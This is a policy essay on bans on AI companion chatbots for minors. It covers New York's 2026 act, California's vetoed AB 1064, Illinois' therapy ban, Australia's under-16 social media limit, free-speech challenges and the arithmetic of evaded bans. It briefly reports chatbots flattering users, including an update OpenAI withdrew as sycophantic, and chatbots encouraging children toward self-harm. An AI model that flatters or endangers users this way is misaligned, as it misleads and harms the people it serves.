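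EU lawmakers chose the simpler kind of ban when they extended the list in 2026. Early that year, the spread of sexualized images of real women and children made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international outcry. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under such a rule, a case depends on what the image shows and whether the person agreed to it. A woman whose face appears in such an image does not have to show that she lost a job or became depressed.

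### What a ban gains

Under a ban, companies know in advance what they may not do. A developer reading New York's list in November 2026 could see that its chatbot must not tell a child it misses her, and could remove that behavior before the law took effect. Under negligence law, the developer would have to guess what a jury might decide years later. Bans can also take effect quickly. Legislators introduced New York's bill in January 2026, and it takes effect eleven months later, less time than researchers would need to run and analyze a one-year study.

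A category ban also makes a case much easier to prove. An investigator in New York could open an account, skip any age check and start talking to the chatbot. She wouldn't have to pretend to be a child, because the act treats every unchecked user as one. If the chatbot told her that it loved her, a screenshot and the company's age-check records would prove most of the case. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl had to consider eleven experts on general causation before the social media cases could go to trial. A case under New York's act might need an expert on how the software works, but not on how it affects children.

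A category ban is harder to apply to chatbots because their replies vary by chance. A developer can only make a forbidden reply rare, whereas a shop can decide never to sell alcohol to a minor. If one reply in 100,000 breaks the rules and children receive ten million replies a day, the company commits 100 breaches a day and, on the strictest count, risks $2.5 million in penalties. The act defines an unsafe feature as a "design feature" that generates such output at any point in a conversation, and companies will probably argue that a rare slip is an accident, not a design feature. If courts accept that, the attorney general will need evidence of how often the slips occur or of what the company did about them.

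Harm can also become an issue if a company challenges the ban itself. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California's studies showed at best a correlation between such games and aggression, and the Court held that this was not enough to justify restricting protected speech. The GUARD Act's sponsors seem to have prepared for such a challenge, since their findings describe protecting children from AI companions as a "compelling governmental interest", a phrase from the constitutional test. If courts decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech and apply that test in full, a state may have to prove general causation after all. It would do so once for the whole class, without having to prove what happened to a particular child, but it would face the same shortage of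 studies that families face now.

### Disputes about definitions

Because a category ban doesn't require proof of harm, the parties argue about whether the product or its conduct fits the ban's wording. Companies try to influence that wording before the law passes. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get state rules worded to exempt some of their key products. A company that wins an exemption for general assistants doesn't have to show that they are safe.

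New York's list of banned behaviors leaves much open to dispute. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes the head of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, who calls it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country, and a policy analyst who finds several of its categories broad or undefined. "Flattery" is one of the undefined ones. If the girl shows her chatbot a poem she has written and it replies that the poem is beautiful, whether the company has broken the law depends on which of several meanings a court gives the word "flattery".

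In its broadest sense, flattery is any praise. Under that definition, a transcript would quickly settle the case, but a chatbot could not tell a child "well done" after a correct algebra answer. The dictionary meaning is closer to insincere or excessive praise. A chatbot has no obvious sincerity to test, so the court would have to decide whether the praise was excessive, which would require someone to judge how good the poem was.

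"Sycophancy", which appears beside "flattery" in the act, has a more technical meaning among researchers. Cheng and colleagues measured it by comparing how often models and people endorsed the same conduct. A regulator could use that method, but a single transcript would not be enough. The regulator would need hundreds of conversations, a group of people to supply the baseline, and a decision about how far a chatbot may exceed it. Developers can probably run such tests themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI recognized the behavior in ChatGPT and withdrew an update that it described as overly flattering or agreeable.

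A court might also read the word in light of the act's title, which refers to "unsafe" features, and limit it to praise that tends to make children dependent. That reading would exempt the algebra tutor, but it would also require evidence of how praise affects children, which is much of the proof the legislature had tried to make unnecessary. The Supreme Court did something similar in its tying cases when it made the per se rule depend on the seller's economic power, which the plaintiff then had to prove.

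The attorney general can define flattery by regulation, and could do so before January 1. A regulation might allow praise for a specific piece of work but forbid praise of the child as a person, or set a maximum score on a standard test of sycophancy. Either rule would be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but companies could follow it and investigators could check compliance. Without a regulation, a company sued over flattery could also argue that the word is too vague to enforce, since American courts can refuse to apply laws that do not give fair notice of what they forbid. The attorney general's first case would probably be over a chatbot that told a child it was a real person, rather than over flattery.

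## Harmless uses caught and harmful uses missed

A category ban can forbid harmless uses and miss harmful ones, because it decides cases by a definition that can only approximate the harm that worried the legislature. If a court read "flattery" broadly, New York's law would forbid an algebra tutor's harmless praise. Yet a plain chatbot that never flattered anyone could keep a fourteen-year-old talking until two in the morning without breaking it, because none of the law's twelve bans limits hours of use. The first mistake makes a ban over-inclusive, as the price-fixing rule in *Maricopa* was, and the second makes it under-inclusive.

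### Counting the mistakes

Every definition of a banned class sorts uses into four groups: harmful and caught, harmful and missed, harmless and caught, and harmless and left alone. In an example with invented numbers, a legislature is choosing between a broad definition and a narrow one. There are 1,000 uses, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and each use is one child's use of one chatbot.

| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
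|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 95 | 40 |
| Harmful, missed | 5 | 60 |
| Harmless, caught | 600 | 30 |
| Harmless, left alone | 300 | 870 |

The broad definition misses only 5 harmful uses, while the narrow one misses 60. But 600 of the 695 uses the broad definition catches (86 percent) never hurt anyone, compared with 30 of 70 (43 percent) for the narrow one. The narrow definition makes fewer mistakes in total, 90 against 605, but comparing those totals treats a missed harmful use as no worse than a lost harmless one. Few people would accept that if the harm was a suicide attempt and the loss was a homework helper.

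The choice between the definitions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Moving from the narrow definition to the broad one stops 55 more harmful uses and 570 more harmless ones, so it is worth doing only if missing one harmful use is worse than losing 570/55, or about 10.4, harmless ones. If missing one harmful use is as bad as losing 20 harmless ones, the mistakes add up to 5 × 20 + 600 = 700 under the broad definition and 60 × 20 + 30 = 1,230 under the narrow one, so the broad definition is better. If the ratio is 5, the totals are 625 and 330, and the narrow definition is better. Someone who pictures the harm as serious illness will think even 10 is a very low ratio. Someone who pictures the harm as a winter of slightly worse sleep, and the harmless use as a lonely boy's only confidant, might set the ratio below 1.

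The break-even ratio also depends on how common harm is, which nobody knows for companion chatbots. If only 10 uses in 1,000 were harmful and both definitions stayed as accurate as before, the broad one would stop 5.5 more harmful uses but also 627 more harmless ones. The break-even ratio would then be 114.

Better drafting helps only up to a point, because a definition describes a product and the harm depends partly on who is using it. If a warm chatbot injures one child in twenty and does nothing to the other nineteen, a ban that protects the one also takes the chatbot away from the nineteen, however it is worded. An age limit tries to sort by user instead, but does so crudely.

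### California's "not foreseeably capable" test

California's legislature tried to draft narrowly in 2025. Its bill AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, passed the Senate 31 to 6 and then the Assembly 60 to 8. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering the user's information and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. All three were necessary. It did not bar children from such chatbots outright. A company could offer one to a child if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct:

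- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexual interaction
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards

The state Assembly's analysis, *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (Tosney, 2025), calls this a closed list of the most egregious behaviors. Few people would defend any of them, except perhaps a little validation. The word "capable" caused the trouble, because no developer can rule out a rare forbidden reply, and any developer who follows the news could foresee one.

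Testing cannot rule out rare failures. If a developer runs *n* conversations and sees no failure, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At a million children's conversations a day, that rate would produce about 30 failures a day.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that general-purpose models could not comply without excluding everyone under 18. Tosney quotes its examples, which vary in quality. A model that gives healthy-eating tips to a child with an undisclosed eating disorder might seem to encourage the disorder, but that would stretch the meaning of "encourage". The coalition's stronger examples were a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real and a child who asks whether a sick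 parent will die. A kind answer to either could put the child's wishes ahead of accuracy.

Read literally, the bill set a test that no general model could pass, as the coalition said. A court might have read it less strictly, since "foreseeable" in negligence law usually means what a reasonable person would anticipate, and a model with good safeguards might have met that standard. But the bill also let private plaintiffs sue, and a company deciding whether to admit teenagers would not have wanted to risk a jury trial over whether its model met the standard.

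The argument against the definition was weaker. In a letter asking for a veto, CCIA (2025) considered the definition's three elements separately, arguing that most chatbots remember context, most will discuss personal matters, and even asking whether the user needs anything could count as an emotional question. But the bill covered only chatbots that had all three features and simulated a humanlike relationship with them. CCIA also gave a tech support bot as its example of accidental coverage, though it had acknowledged that the bill excluded customer service. Its worst-case estimate, a loss of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in state taxes, assumed that a bill about users under 18 would cost California most of the economic gains from AI.

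Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He called the behaviors on the list abhorrent but wrote that the restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. The bill did not require companies to shut teenagers out, so he was predicting how they would react. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that nobody knew what changes would have satisfied him.

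The law he signed in September 2026, with its risk assessments and audits, suggests an answer. Levy reports that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks. A developer can prove that it made an effort, but it could never prove that its model is unable to misbehave.

### New York's broad class

In 2026, New York's legislators instead defined a class that covers nearly every chatbot, but a company can keep serving children if it removes the twelve features. The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, objected in May in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the definition included tutoring and homework tools, reading and language apps, accessibility aids, coding assistants and shopping bots, none of which, it said, posed the dangers of a companion chatbot. It predicted that poorer students, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose the most.

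The Business Council was criticizing an earlier version, which banned the pronouns "I", "my" and "me", so a shopping assistant could not have said "I found three options for you". It also let families sue, and presumed that the chatbot had caused a child's self-harm unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. They kept the wide definition, which covers homework helpers, almost word for word, but changed its name from "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion".

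The final text's exemptions cover a single-purpose shopping bot but may not cover a tutor, even one that teaches algebra and refuses other subjects. The act has no exemption for education, and although such a tutor might qualify as "research or technical assistance", tutoring is not obviously either.

A tool that falls within the class can still teach algebra without the listed features, so the Business Council exaggerated when it said the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools. Some of the Council's examples don't violate the text. For instance, "How can I help you today?" is a question about a task, not an emotion. In other examples, a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer" has arguably offered a personal opinion and some flattery, and a mental health app that opens with "How are you feeling?" has asked the kind of unprompted question that the act forbids.

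The memory rule is the strongest example. Read literally, its ban on using health information from earlier sessions means that a blind teenager who told her assistant on Monday that she can't see its charts must tell it again on Tuesday. A boy with a nut allergy must mention it every time he asks for a recipe. Worse, if a child told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts last week, it could not take them into account when she writes tonight. Hochul presented the rule as a protection for sensitive information, and it will protect many children's information, but it removes a safeguard for these three. The attorney general can write rules to carry out the act but may not have the power to create exceptions.

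The sponsors answered the general objection by putting the burden on companies. In the floor debate, Assemblymember Alex Bores argued that anyone who cannot make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*. Senator Kristen Gonzalez said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers", LaCasse reports. This reply is good where the feature serves the company more than the child, since a tutor loses little by not pretending to have feelings, but it is weak in the case of the boy with the allergy, because the missing feature made the product safe.

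### Bans that miss the general assistant

A law aimed only at products sold as companions would leave out the systems that most people confide in. Adam Raine's parents blame ChatGPT for his death in their lawsuit, and ChatGPT is a general assistant, the same kind of app that other students use for homework. A ban that listed only Character.AI and Replika would have missed his case.

Supporters of AB 1064 replied that a definition can depend on what a product does rather than how its maker markets it. Common Sense Media and its allies pointed out that features built to create attachment regularly appear in chatbots not intended as companions. Tosney concludes that the bill's definition covered the version of ChatGPT that Raine used.

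That conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI would have fought it. Because the definition required all three features, a company could avoid it by removing one of them. An assistant that remembers everything and talks about personal matters for hours, but never asks an unprompted question about feelings, would fall outside the definition, yet it could still tell a desperate teenager something dangerous. Much of what the Raine family alleges, including encouragement and information about methods, does not depend on simulated friendship.

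New York's 2026 act avoids this gap. Its definition has no emotional element to remove, and its list names the dangerous output, so an assistant that facilitates a minor's suicide breaks the law whether or not it acted like a friend. But the act also covers harmless uses, as the allergy and algebra tutor examples show. New York also kept its 2025 law, which uses the three-part test, so the state now has laws with both definitions.

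The 2026 act misses other harmful uses. It does not protect nineteen-year-olds, and it does not apply if the girl stays awake in bed for an hour with a chatbot dull enough to comply. A legislature could add a time limit, but that would also restrict a teenager who spends four hours on a chemistry project.

### What children might lose

Opponents of bans point to benefits that children would lose, and the evidence for them is uneven.

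Of the benefits of AI companions, a ban would most directly remove the comfort they give isolated teenagers. People report feeling less lonely just after a chat. In the University of British Columbia's trial, though, the chatbot did only as well as a daily journal, which suggests that people might easily get most of that comfort in other ways. The students in that trial were not especially isolated, so the result may not hold for teenagers who are. RAND found that most young people who took their distress to a chatbot had told no one else. Chatbots may be reaching children whom nobody else reaches, or they may be making it easier for children to hide their distress.

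Survey answers don't settle which uses are harmful. A coalition letter in Tosney's analysis says about a third of teenagers use AI companions for social purposes and often find them as satisfying as real friends, while about a third of users report bad experiences. A child's satisfaction with an AI companion could be a benefit or the first sign of harm, and the answers don't show which.

Some benefits to disabled users hardly need a trial. A blind pupil can tell whether a program that describes pictures works for her, and a dyslexic pupil can tell whether one that simplifies pages does. The Business Council offered no figures on how many children depend on such tools. A well-drafted ban on AI companions would preserve nearly all of this benefit, since describing a picture requires no simulated affection. It is harder to show that a patient, humanlike partner helps some autistic teenagers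 practice conversation. Autistic teenagers also figure in the case for a ban. A Texas family alleges in a lawsuit that their autistic 17-year-old son became attached to a chatbot, withdrew from his family and lost about 20 pounds, and that the chatbot had encouraged him to cut himself. Neither a lawsuit's allegations nor anecdotes about teenagers who benefited can show how common either outcome is.

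Newsom's main concern was that adolescents get practice with AI. He wrote that they need to learn how these systems work and how to judge their output, and that the state could not prepare them for a future full of AI by keeping them away from it. His argument is a forecast, and he cited no research in his message. He may well be right about general assistants, but the argument proves little about companions, because a student can learn to spot a false claim or a biased summary on an assistant that has no personality. He also assumed that people who start at 18 would not catch up quickly, which nobody has measured.

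The objection that bans prevent beneficial uses is therefore strongest against bans that exclude minors from whole products, particularly general assistants, and weakest against bans on individual features. A ban on memory is an exception, because several of the uses above depend on that feature.

### Free speech as a limit

US courts also consider both kinds of error when a law restricts speech because of its content. They usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. An over-inclusive law suppresses speech the state had no need to suppress, and an under-inclusive one suggests that the state was not really pursuing the interest it claims. Under this test, a legislature that chose the broad definition in the invented example would have to explain the 600 harmless uses it caught, and one that chose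 the narrow definition would have to explain the 60 harmful uses it missed.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision on violent video games, shows how much proof this can require. California admitted that it could not show that the games directly caused harm to minors. Its studies found effects such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing, which looked no different from the effects of other violent media. The U.S. Supreme Court also doubted that a state could punish a company for speaking to children just in case their parents disapproved.

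The Court was more lenient in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to check that visitors were adults. The Court upheld the law, six to three, under intermediate scrutiny, which means a law must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that states may already keep such material from minors, so an age check burdens adults only incidentally. Texas did not have to prove that pornography had injured any particular child. A state can rely on this ruling to defend a law that bars chatbots from sexual conversation with minors, but probably not one that bars friendly conversation, because friendliness is not a category of speech that states may withhold from children.

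Courts disagreed in 2026 about where social media laws fall between these two cases. Virginia had set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16. In February, less than two months after the limit took effect, a federal judge temporarily blocked it because the trade association NetChoice would probably win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). Six months later, the states obtained a similar limit by agreement when Meta accepted a two-hour default in its settlement. In June, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*).

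California fared better with a law that bars companies from sending minors algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a federal judge refused to block it in August, reasoning that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the ruling went against Meta, Google and TikTok.

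The most detailed ruling is *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an Ohio law requiring a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens a social media account. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and still ruled for the state. He distinguished *Brown* partly because Ohio's law did not control which ideas children could see. He also thought Ohio had better evidence than California had in *Brown*, since the U.S. Surgeon General and other researchers had linked social media to depression and body dysmorphia. Clay acknowledged that much of this research showed only correlation, but he found it sufficient because the link seemed "neither novel nor implausible", which is a much easier test to meet than proof of a direct causal link.

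Ohio's victory is narrow, because no other judge on the panel endorsed Clay's view of the evidence. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not done the groundwork needed to strike down a law in all its applications, and Judge Kevin Ritz would have held that the law failed strict scrutiny. Both sides had agreed to do without expert testimony, so nobody cross-examined a researcher. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, see it as evidence that the approval of age checks for pornography is spreading to ordinary websites. In late August, the same appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a similar law in Tennessee, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court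 Says* (2026).

Clay's reasoning does not bind New York's courts, and it would give the state only limited help if they followed it. Ohio's law did not regulate content, but New York's list largely restricts what a chatbot may tell a child. Clay also called parental consent a marginal burden, whereas New York's act does not let parents consent. Adding a consent clause might not save the act, because the Court was suspicious of parental vetoes in *Brown*. The research on chatbots is also newer and less extensive than the social media research that satisfied Clay.

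No court seems to have ruled yet on a statute about companion chatbots. The nearest ruling on an AI ban concerns a Minnesota law that forbids companies to let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. The harm in that case is unusually clear, but on October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while Elon Musk's xAI challenges it as a restriction on free speech, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A district judge had refused to do so in September, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The appeals court's order is temporary and may not indicate who will win.

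Before any of these tests applies, a court has to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that they are, and that letting government decide what AI may tell people would be worse. Early in the Garcia case over Character.AI, Judge Conway declined to hold that they are. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University is now asking a federal court to reject the same free speech defense from OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The California ruling on feeds might help states here if a judge decided that a flattering chatbot, like a feed, mirrors its user. But a chatbot composes sentences, which looks more like speech than choosing the order of other people's videos does.

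If the replies are speech, some parts of a ban are much more open to a First Amendment challenge than others. Rules against sexual material for minors look safest. Rules against posing as human are probably fairly safe too, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, although a company would argue that a character in a story is not a claim. The ban on facilitating suicide addresses a grave and immediate danger, but it is vulnerable because the word "facilitate" might cover a frank answer to a health question.

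New York's bans on opinions, flattery and emotional remarks are much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Each forbids a lawful message because of its content, and only the flattery ban is supported by controlled experiments. The memory rule regulates data more than messages, which may help the state, but in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing. A complete ban on use by minors, like the one in the GUARD Act, most resembles the video game law struck down in *Brown*. CCIA cited *Brown* in opposing AB 1064 and added that 16- and 17-year-olds have stronger speech rights than younger children.

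Age checks may be the most serious weakness, because adults have to pass them too, and *Paxton* approved them only for sexual material. New York's act has a severability clause, so if a court finds one part invalid, the rest stays in force. A court could strike out the flattery provision with little damage to the rest of the act. But if it struck out the age checks, a company could supply all twelve features to any child whose age it had avoided learning.

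## How bans are evaded and where users go

A company can sometimes avoid paying damages by going bankrupt, but it can get around a ban more cheaply by relabeling its product, redesigning it to fall just outside the definition, or persuading the legislature to exempt it. Users can give a false age, borrow an account, switch to a foreign service, use a general assistant as a companion, or run a model on a home computer. The product usually stays much the same when a firm evades a ban, but users who evade one may end up with something worse, so a ban can leave children less safe than no ban.

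### Therapy or wellness

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and billing, but may not let it make treatment decisions or counsel their clients. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation without showing that a chatbot's advice hurt anyone.

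The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. That definition alone might cover a meditation app, but the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Whether a product is banned therefore depends largely on what the company claims. Suppose two chatbots give identical replies to a woman who can't stop crying after her divorce. A company that calls its chatbot an AI therapist is breaking the law, while one that calls it a wellness companion can argue that it sells self-help. App makers know this boundary well, because US medical device regulators have long left alone low-risk "general wellness" products that make no claim to treat a disease.

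The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a mental health app, had responded to the Illinois ban by blocking users in the state and urging them to write to their legislators. Earkick stayed available but changed its website's description of its chatbot from an empathetic AI counselor to a chatbot for self care. As far as press reports showed, Illinois had not fined anyone by then.

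The company behind Ash complained that the law shut out apps like Ash but left general chatbots alone. The complaint was self-interested but largely right, since ChatGPT is not sold as a therapist and young people in distress already use general assistants. The new wording still helps, because fewer users will mistake the app for a real therapist. But if a company can comply by changing its website, Illinois has in practice banned only the claim to offer therapy, and the same conversations can continue.

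### Lobbying over the definition

A company that influences a law's definitions before it passes may never need to relabel its products to avoid the law. McQue reported for NPR in September 2026 that Google had been helping to write state chatbot safety laws while pushing for loopholes in them. Her story features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Google was among the companies the family sued. Legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, as New York's dropped ban on the word "I" shows, but a company seeking exemptions for its own products is not a neutral adviser.

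Some of the most useful loopholes depend on what a company knows about a user's age. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar chatbot bills in six states. Hawaii's protections for children would apply only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's would cover only minors who hold accounts. Safety advocates object that a company could ignore strong signs that a user is a child, particularly one who chats without an account. Such wording also lets a company lower its legal risk by not asking users their age. New York avoided this problem by requiring an age check before a chatbot may use the listed features.

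The Australian government had promised to exempt YouTube from its social media age limit because of the service's educational value, but it reversed itself in July 2025 on the regulator's advice. The exemption would have covered the service children used most. In a later survey by the regulator, 78 percent of children aged 10 to 15 had used YouTube in the previous four weeks, more than twice as many as had used TikTok.

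A ban may leave the underlying technology available even if it defines the banned product well. In *Government Has a Choice*, a critique of Canadian proposals, Geist points out that a rule aimed at consumer products such as ChatGPT would leave the same models available through other companies' apps and through AI features in search engines and office software. A banned AI companion could therefore return under another company's name, using the same model.

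### Australia's under-16 limit

Australia is the largest test of how users respond to a ban. Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Courts can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by March 2026 they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably duplicates or dormant.

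Surveys of children show a much smaller change. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. About 13 percent of the children had lost or given up all their accounts on restricted platforms, and most of them still used the platforms without an account. Only 3 percent had both given up their accounts and stopped using the platforms.

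Independent surveys found similar results. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that, depending on the platform, 15 to 19 percent used a fake account and 9 to 29 percent used someone else's. A poll for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that supports internet restrictions, found that 61 percent of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts could still use at least one. Of those still on the platforms, 70 percent said getting around the ban was easy, according to Reason (2026).

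Most children who still had accounts had needed little effort to evade the ban. Half told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and only 7 percent had used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. Children could give more than one reason. The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* argues that platforms have barely used age checks, so nobody has properly tested the law. The association's members sell age checks, but the survey supports the argument.

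The checks that platforms did use were also weak. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which 31 percent of children had undergone a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the regulator found some platforms let children repeat a check until they got a result over 16. If a scan wrongly passed a fourteen-year-old one time in five and attempts were independent, she would have a 67 percent chance of passing within five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because the software scans the same face each time, but a limit on retries would still help.

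The regulator found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. This is weak evidence about whether social media harms them, because so few had stopped using it. If 5 percent of children quit and each improved by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all children would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, a trial would need about 160,000 children per group to detect that. The survey also had no comparison group, and the summer holidays fell between its two rounds. Complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February were much the same as a year earlier, according to EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects*.

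Children did use some other services more. The share who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and the share who had used Pinterest in the past four weeks rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. Their use of AI chatbots did not change measurably. Downloads of smaller social apps rose briefly. eSafety's *Log 201 Document Set* (2026), a set of government briefings, records 1,571 downloads of Bluesky in the first week of December and 136 in the last two weeks of the month. These figures are weak evidence against the fear that a ban drives children to obscure services, because most children never had to leave the platforms they already used.

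Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some of these parents may have assumed that the law was working. This looks like a worse side effect, because a child who hides her use is less likely to ask a parent for help when something goes wrong.

Enforcement of Australia's ban has been slow because the law requires "reasonable steps", which is a standard rather than a fixed rule. The regulator, eSafety, said in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* in March 2026 that it was moving to enforcement but would have to prove more than that some children still had accounts. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, later told senators, "we do not have a fine-issuing button" (eSafety, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). In July she told a Senate inquiry that a penalty case was unlikely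 to succeed because she could not compel platforms to hand over key documents (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). The regulator does not have to prove that Instagram harmed a child, but it does have to prove how carefully Instagram checked the child's age, and the company holds that evidence.

### Britain's age checks and Character.AI's own limit

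Since July 25, 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required websites that show pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Within about two weeks, British visits to Pornhub fell by 47 percent, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Part of that fall came from VPNs, which can make a British user show up in the data as a foreign visitor. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million by mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November.

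Other users moved to sites that ignored the law. The Washington Post examined the 90 pornography sites with the most British visitors that summer and found that 14 had no age checks. All 14 had gained visitors. Neither the traffic data nor the VPN figures separate children from adults who dislike showing identification, so we can't tell from them how many children stopped visiting pornography sites. They do show that a ban can move customers from compliant companies to ones that ignore it.

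In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Two months earlier it had fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. If a foreign company has no staff or assets in Britain, Ofcom's main remaining option is to ask a court to block the site or order its suppliers to stop serving it.

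The closest precedent for companion chatbots is a company's voluntary restriction. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit until then. It offered them a feature for making interactive stories instead. Its chief executive said that minors made up less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the change affected up to two million people, not counting any who had lied about their age. The company combined its own age-estimation software with checks by outside vendors.

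No one seems to have published a count of where those teenagers went. Some presumably stayed by passing as adults, and some must have moved to other companion apps. Many would not have needed another companion app, because they could talk about their troubles with the general assistants that most young people already use. Character.AI's records of closed accounts could not show what its former users did next, and Australia's count of removed accounts did not show this either.

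### The arithmetic of displacement

Two numbers largely determine whether an evaded ban still helps. The *share stopped* is the fraction of banned use that ends rather than moves elsewhere. The *substitute harm ratio* is the harm per user from the replacement use divided by the harm per user from the banned use.

Suppose 10,000 children use a companion chatbot and 100 of them come to serious harm. After a ban, 6,000 of the children stop using companion chatbots and the other 4,000 move to a foreign service. If that service is equally harmful, 40 children come to serious harm. If it is 2.5 times as harmful, the total is 100 again, and the ban has not reduced harm. If it is 4 times as harmful, the total is 160, and the ban has increased harm even though most children stopped.

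If *s* is the share of use the ban stops and *r* is the substitute harm ratio, total harm after the ban is (1 − *s*) × *r* times what it was before. The ban raises total harm when *r* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*), which is 1.25 if the ban stops 20 percent of use, 2.5 if it stops 60 percent, and 10 if it stops 90 percent. Children who stay on the banned service count as not stopped, and their ratio is usually about 1.

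A ban on minors can make a chatbot more harmful to those who stay on it by lying about their age. A fourteen-year-old who registers as nineteen to keep her chatbot loses whatever protections the company gives minors, such as parental controls or a block on sexual content.

The formula also treats all users alike, which overstates the ban's benefit if the most attached users are the least willing to quit. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 children are deeply attached and account for 55 of the 100 cases of harm, while the other 9,000 account for 45. If the 6,000 who stop all come from the less attached group, the ban removes only 30 cases. The 4,000 who do not stop would have accounted for the other 70, so a substitute 1.43 times as harmful would cancel the gain.

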